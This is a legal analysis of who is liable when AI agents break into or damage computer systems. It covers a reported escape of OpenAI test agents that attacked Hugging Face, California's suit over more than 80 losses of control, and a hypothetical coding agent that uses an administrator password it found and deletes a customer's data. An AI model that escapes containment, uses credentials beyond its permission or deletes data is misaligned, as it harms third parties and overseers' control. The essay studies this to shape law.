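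LASST also cites a Californian law that took effect in January. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This should prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents for the damage. The law probably doesn't establish that anyone at the company knew about the break-in, because it only removes a defence and the plaintiff must still prove its case.

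OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The court may dismiss it without deciding these questions, because LASST must show that it was itself harmed. LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack as its injury. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the company wasn't taking action.

California's attorney general chose claims that depend less on intent, namely unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, but it also told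 the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. That many incidents would make it harder for any company to argue that it hadn't known what its agents might do next.

### Should an agent's knowledge count as its operator's?

There is a good case for treating an agent's acts as those of the company that runs it. The company chooses the goal, the tools and the safeguards, and benefits if the agent succeeds. American companies can already be guilty of crimes that employees commit in the course of their work. Without a similar rule for agents, a company could gain from a break-in for which it would have been liable if an employee had done it. Whitmer wants legal mechanisms that connect such harm to a responsible human or company.

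Attributing an agent's knowledge to its operator is harder to justify. Courts would have to infer that knowledge from text the model writes while it works, which newer models need less and less. Two agents could do the same thing, and only the operator of the one that wrote more would be guilty. An ordinary developer who only wanted a working login page could also become a criminal because the coding agent had noted that the administrator's password belonged to someone else.

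A better rule would attribute the agent's acts to its operator but still require a person at fault. This would settle who accessed the computer, but not how much fault is enough. The present standard of fault creates a bad incentive, because a company can reduce its exposure under hacking law by supervising its agents less. A developer who lets the coding agent use the administrator's password when it requests approval has created evidence of intent, whereas nobody at the retail company, which switched off approval requests, knew what its agent was doing.

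### A recklessness offence

A recklessness offence would weaken that incentive. It would apply to a person who runs an agent without reasonable containment despite knowing of a serious risk that it will enter other people's systems. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should make it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real cyber harm. The offence would cover a case like the July attack only if it applied to running an agent as well as releasing one.

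A negligence standard would also punish people who never thought about the risk but should have, which seems too harsh for criminal law. A small shop that installs a coding agent with the maker's default settings may have been careless, but it has little in common with a laboratory that removes safeguards from a model it knows can break into networks.

Widening the criminal law has other drawbacks. A company that reported an escape would be supplying evidence against its own staff, so it might report less. Broad hacking laws can also restrict useful work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the ACLU, two civil-liberties organisations, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the law. Export rules have raised similar concerns. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international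 agreement on arms and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to its list of controlled items. Happe and colleagues report that the controls hindered researchers from sharing flaws across borders. After researchers and major companies protested, the United States declined to implement the original wording, and the arrangement's members narrowed it.

These objections are a better reason to narrow the offence than to reject it. The offence could require that the operator actually knew of the risk, apply only to agents that tests had shown could break into networks, and exempt operators that had tested their containment against a comparable model. Prompt reporting could reduce the penalty. The retail company would then rarely have to worry about prosecution.

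### Exemptions for security research

Researchers often look for flaws in systems whose owners haven't hired them, so they can't rely on a contract. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, provided the work is designed to avoid harm and its findings are used mainly to improve security. This policy is not a statutory defence, so companies can still sue and states can still prosecute. It also gives no protection under foreign law, which matters if an agent follows a link to a server in another country.

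Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defence specifically for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share flaws, provided they met certain safeguards. Portugal adopted an exemption that month for researchers who report flaws promptly and do no more than necessary to find them. It excludes methods such as phishing, password theft and installing malware.

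These exemptions fit offensive agents badly. The American policy depends on the researcher's purpose and precautions, which a person can settle before the work starts. Portugal's exemption depends partly on the methods used, which an agent may choose later. A researcher could start an agent with good intentions and lose the exemption because the agent then stole a password. Happe and colleagues also note that people now need much less skill to use such tools, so a defence open to anyone with a good purpose could protect an amateur who does not know how to contain them.

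A workable research defence for agents would therefore need conditions on how the agents run. The law could require researchers to block forbidden methods in software, keep a log outside the agent's reach and stop the agent as soon as it goes beyond the permitted targets. For research models that could sabotage critical infrastructure on their own, Happe and colleagues recommend testing only in isolated environments. The defence should still cover an accidental escape from a well-tested environment. Otherwise, even the most careful researchers would risk prosecution for the kind of unexpected behaviour their work is meant to find.

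## Who pays when an agent does damage?

A victim who sues for compensation usually doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. It may be enough to show that a company was careless or sold a defective product. But courts have seldom made software companies pay for security failures, and the rules that protect those companies apply differently when the software is an agent.

### Why software makers have rarely paid

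Most software licences disclaim responsibility for faults and cap any payment, often at what the customer paid over the past year. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited the company's liability to a few million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which a contract can't easily exclude.

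A liability cap in a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Agents act on other people's systems, so their victims include strangers who never accepted a cap. But a retail company that had agreed to the cap would still be bound by it if its own coding agent wrecked its online shop.

Strangers have more trouble with the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence claims by people who lost only money, without any injury or damage to property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers when residents moved out. Judges fear that one mistake would otherwise expose a company to claims from everyone who lost money because of it. An agent that deletes a stranger's database comes closer to damaging property, though American courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If an agent only copies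 files, the owner still has them, and its loss is the money it spends on investigators and new passwords.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The rule developed for physical goods, and courts have struggled to classify software, which a company may sell as a copy, rent as a service or write to order. Agents strengthen the case for treating software as a product. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its maker can argue that a person chose to follow it or that the advice was speech, but neither argument works well when an agent has itself deleted a folder.

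When a criminal exploits a flaw, the software's maker can also argue that the crime caused the loss. Courts accept this less readily if the crime was foreseeable. In the July attack, the company that ran the agents had also built them, so there was no outside criminal to blame. If a criminal uses prompt injection on the office assistant, its maker can raise this defence. But anyone who sells such an assistant in 2026 knows about the technique, so the crime is easy to foresee.

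### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes several of these obstacles, but only for private individuals. It replaces rules from 1985. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date.

Many countries will be late in putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it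 as far as possible.

#### Software as a product

Under the new product liability directive, software is a product however it reaches the user. The directive therefore covers an office assistant that runs in a browser, which the Cyber Resilience Act usually leaves out. The Act also leaves out rented models, but under the directive an agent's maker is liable for a defect in any component it builds in. The component's manufacturer is also liable, and each is liable for the full amount, so the victim can collect it from whichever can pay.

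Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for the software's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what they will connect it to, and whether it can learn after release. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable failure in the manual.

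#### Defects that appear later

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a missing safety update, and that cause is within its control. The manufacturer has that control for as long as it can supply updates.

This covers much behavioural drift. If the office assistant becomes unsafe because its maker switched to a new model, the maker can't rely on good test results from before the switch. The maker's liability is less clear if a payments tool that the employee connected causes the problem. Under the directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

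A manufacturer also avoids liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a company can't plead ignorance of published research on agents that misuse passwords. Countries may remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

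#### Easier proof

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form a non-specialist can follow. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example by lacking a log that the law requires.

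Some claimants will have the logs but still be unable to show what went wrong inside the model. If proving this is excessively difficult for technical reasons, they need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

### Why a breached company may have no claim

These advantages belong to natural persons (human beings). They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

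If a freelance photographer's laptop is also the family computer and a defective agent ruins it, the photographer can claim for the laptop. The photographer can also claim for deleted family pictures, unless they could be recovered for free, for example from a backup. The photographer can't claim for clients' pictures on the same disk.

A company whose servers an agent has breached can't claim compensation under the directive. The directive compensates only human beings, and it doesn't cover data used professionally. If the agent copied files without deleting them, it destroyed nothing, and the directive leaves data leaks to data-protection law. Investigation costs and lost business are purely economic losses, which don't trigger liability by themselves. Hugging Face would therefore have had no claim under the directive even if the agents in July had been a commercial product on sale in Europe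 under the new rules.

The directive doesn't affect other claims under national law, so a company whose systems were breached can still sue for negligence or breach of contract. It then has to prove its case without the directive's eased rules.

#### The AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with this. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which companies as well as individuals could have brought. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive aimed to strengthen plaintiffs' procedural protection. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to what the AI did.

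In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that its internal market committee had considered the law premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

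Victims of coding agents probably lost less from the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive than it seems. Its disclosure rules would have applied only to systems in the AI Act's high-risk class, which doesn't include coding agents. For other systems, a court could have presumed a causal link only where it found the link excessively difficult to prove.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

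American victims rely mainly on state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects it to govern most frontier AI development until lawmakers write stronger rules that apply before harm occurs. Ramakrishnan describes tort law as society's most general legal mechanism for serious risks of physical injury. That focus on physical injury is a weakness here, because agents on a network mostly damage data, services and bank balances.

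In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. The law is unsettled on how far AI companies owe this duty to people who never used their products. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a lawsuit by a woman who says that a user of OpenAI's service harassed and threatened her. She alleges negligent entrustment, the theory that makes people liable for lending a car to a driver they know is dangerous, and says that OpenAI owed a duty to foreseeable victims like her. If courts accept the theory, a victim might argue by analogy that a company is liable for giving an administrator's password to an agent known to misuse passwords.

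Courts have not yet adopted a general product liability rule on what duty AI companies owe or what makes an AI system defective. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) highlights the distinction between a product and a service or expression in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties then settled.

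The National Law Review questions whether design-defect law can work for language models. A plaintiff often has to point to a safer alternative design, but nobody can trace a model's output to a specific piece of programming. This is less of a problem for agents. A plaintiff may never learn why the model deleted a database, but can show that the software's approval check ignored a change of account and that a better check was available and inexpensive.

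#### "The AI did it"

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for the damage it does. The law applies to every company in the chain, so they can't jointly argue that only the agent is at fault.

The law still allows a company to present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and to blame other people or companies. A company could therefore argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. This is close to the argument the law forbids, and courts will have to distinguish the two.

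#### Proposals in Congress

Federal bills take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would be liable in the same way as its developer. The retail company did neither when it left a password in a settings file, so this provision might not apply to it.

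Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI with clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. Relying on a doctor's judgement makes some sense when a model only gives advice, but less when an agent carries out fifty steps before anyone checks them.

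Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. On 2 December 2026, Rossini still saw essential gaps in the liability rules for agents, especially for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

### California v. OpenAI

California's November lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC is the largest test so far of American liability law for agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought it in San Francisco. The complaint's claims are allegations until the court decides.

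The state relies on two old, general legal theories, so it doesn't have to show that the July attack fits the narrow definition of an incident in California's frontier AI law. One rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards, breaking its internal policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

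The other theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state says OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and businesses and the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from it.

To show a pattern, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Stanciuc, the complaint also lists incidents at the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German website, and alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

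Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Other reports describe an internal alert on 19 July, but that alert would have come almost a week after the attack ended, so it may not help the company much.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded in the press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI promised. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable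 by industry standards.

#### What the state could win

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking an injunction, the company's profits from the practices at issue, an order to stop the alleged nuisance, and the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If every loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who received one, the total could be far larger. In a case about surgical mesh, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and the penalties came to about $302 million.

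A nuisance claim gives the court more power over how OpenAI works, but its outcome is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order requiring former lead paint makers to pay to make older homes safe, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid maker. OpenAI could argue that the court has nothing to stop because the attack is over, and the state's best reply is that the testing continues.

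Hugging Face would recover little under either theory. Penalties go to public funds. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally means returning what the defendant took from the victim, and the money Hugging Face spent on clean-up didn't go to OpenAI. To recover that money, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim and overcome the economic loss rule.

In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and strict liability as well as nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A ruling on those claims might clarify product liability more than the Californian case would, but the suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, not break-ins.

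### One deletion, three companies

Suppose the retail company prints photo books and stores its customers' pictures. It uses a coding agent that is sold by a second company and runs on a third company's model. While repairing the login page, the agent finds the administrator's password, logs in to the live database and deletes some folders that it mistakes for old test data. The folders belonged to a small design studio, which now has to spend $60,000 recreating its work.

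| Company | What it did | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Found in tests that the model sometimes uses passwords it comes across; published this in a long report but warned nobody directly | The system provider, which chose the tools and the approval checks |
| System provider | Wrote an approval check that looks at the command but not at the account | The model provider, for the model's choice; the retail company, for the exposed password |
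| Retail company | Left the password in a settings file and never tested its backups | Both providers, because the agent should have asked before deleting anything |

Each company's excuse is partly true, because a better decision by any of them would have saved the files. A court would face this as the many-hands problem. The studio can't claim under the EU's new directive because it is a business and lost professional data. Its contract with the retail company also caps claims at one year's fees, or $600.

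#### A fault rule

Under a fault rule, the studio has to prove that each company it sues was careless. The rule rewards precautions, because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. The rule also spreads the loss among everyone who contributed to it.

If the court treats the files as property and assigns half the fault to the retail company, 30% to the system provider and 20% to the model provider, their shares are $30,000, $18,000 and $12,000. If each owes only its own share and the court enforces the contract cap, the studio gets $600 from the retail company and $30,600 in all. If the system provider is a three-person firm that has gone bankrupt, the total falls to $12,600. Some legal systems would instead let the studio collect everything from any company at fault. The model provider might then pay $59,400, although it was only 20% at fault.

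The studio would first need the logs from three companies and experts to interpret them, which could easily cost more than $60,000. Borrowing the EU directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions and extending them to small businesses would make claims cheaper to prove, but the studio would still bear the risk that a defendant is bankrupt.

#### Strict liability for providers

Under strict liability, the studio would not have to argue about who was careless. The providers know the technology best, and they can spread the cost of accidents over all their customers. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed going further for advanced AI by treating its training and deployment as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives. Whoever carries out such an activity pays for the harm it causes, even without a defect or carelessness.

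The main objection to making providers pay is that they don't control the permissions an agent is given. If they must pay whenever a customer exposes a password, careful customers will subsidise careless ones, and small providers may leave the market. Letting providers recover part of the money from a careless deployer would partly address this. But blasting is still a poor comparison for a coding agent with a key to a test server, because such an agent does little harm if it fails.

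The comparison fits a laboratory's own tests much better. A company that runs a model capable of breaking into networks, with the safeguards off, has chosen a dangerous activity and controls every part of it. The many-hands problem hardly arises, because one company is the model provider, system provider, deployer and user. Strict liability for escapes from such tests would also compensate victims who can't prove what happened inside the laboratory. It would help a company like Hugging Face only if it covered purely economic loss.

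#### Liability for the deployer

An employer usually pays for harm that its employees do in the course of their work. Applying the same rule to agents would make the retail company pay the studio. The company chose to use the agent, benefits from its work and controls what it can access. The studio also knows who the retail company is, but may never have heard of the other two.

In 2020 the European Parliament recommended making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain financial losses, and requiring them to carry insurance. The recommendation never became law.

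A deployer can't retrain the model or rewrite the approval check, and the rule does less to encourage the companies that can to make those changes. The retail company could sue its suppliers, but its contract with them will normally contain a liability cap much like the one it imposed on the studio. Lawmakers could make part of the company's right to recover money from its suppliers impossible to waive. They would also have to stop deployers from using their own terms to avoid liability, as the EU directive does for manufacturers.

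Even then, the rule helps a stranger harmed by an agent only if they can identify the deployer, and a login with a stolen password doesn't show who deployed the agent.

#### Compulsory insurance

None of these rules helps the studio if the company that owes it money can't pay. Many countries require drivers to buy insurance for this reason. Insurers could also encourage good security by charging less for agents with narrow credentials and tested backups.

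Agents are harder to insure than cars because thousands of them may run on the same model. Suppose 10,000 companies each face a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $60,000. The expected annual cost is $60 per company, or $600,000 in total. An insurer can plan for that if the accidents are independent. But if a faulty model update makes 5% of the agents delete files on the same day, the claims come to $30 million, fifty times as much. Some insurers are already reducing their exposure, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies.

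Some researchers have proposed covering AI catastrophes with a scheme similar to the one for nuclear power in the United States. Nuclear plant operators there buy a fixed amount of private insurance, contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and have a legal limit on their total liability. The limit makes the risk insurable, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. For ordinary deletions, a modest compulsory policy would be enough, with an excess so that the deployer still loses something when it is careless.

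The best arrangement for the studio is probably one in which the deployer pays first, has insurance and can recover a fair share from its suppliers. The many-hands problem would remain, but the three companies that hold the logs would argue over it after the studio had been paid.

### How tiers could set the standard of care

Courts need a way to decide how careful a company should have been. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*.

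Suppose it costs the retail company $2,000 a year in staff time to have a person approve every deletion by the coding agent. If an accident on the test server has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $100, and the company can reasonably skip the approvals. The live database holds the work of 200 business customers, so losing it would cost $12 million if each had to spend as much as the studio did. Even a 1% chance of that gives an expected loss of $120,000, so skipping the approvals becomes careless once somebody gives the agent the password to the live database.

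A judge would have to guess at these figures after the accident, when the danger looks obvious. A risk tier can settle the question beforehand for a whole class of agents. If the law put agents that can write to live customer data in a tier that required narrow credentials, approval for deletions and tested backups, the studio could simply show that the retail company had none of these.

Courts already give effect to such duties. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. The EU directive presumes a defect on similar grounds. But this helps victims only if the system's risk tier imposes the relevant duties. The EU AI Act doesn't class the coding agent as high-risk, so a private individual who loses family pictures can't use the Act's rules on logging or human oversight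 to help prove a claim.

If meeting every duty in its tier protected a company from lawsuits, it would have a strong reason to comply but none to deal with a danger that the rules had missed. American courts have long been wary of treating common practice as proof of care. In 1932 they held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugboat owners didn't provide them. A reasonable compromise would be to presume that a compliant company was careful, but let the victim rebut this by showing that the company had understated its agent's permissions or had known of a specific danger and done nothing.

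Without risk tiers in law, courts may turn to companies' own policies, and California's complaint already cites OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its internal rules. Such rules are fair evidence of what a company knew. But if courts treat every breach of them as carelessness, lawyers will advise companies to promise less. A statutory duty avoids this problem because a company can't reduce it by rewriting a policy.
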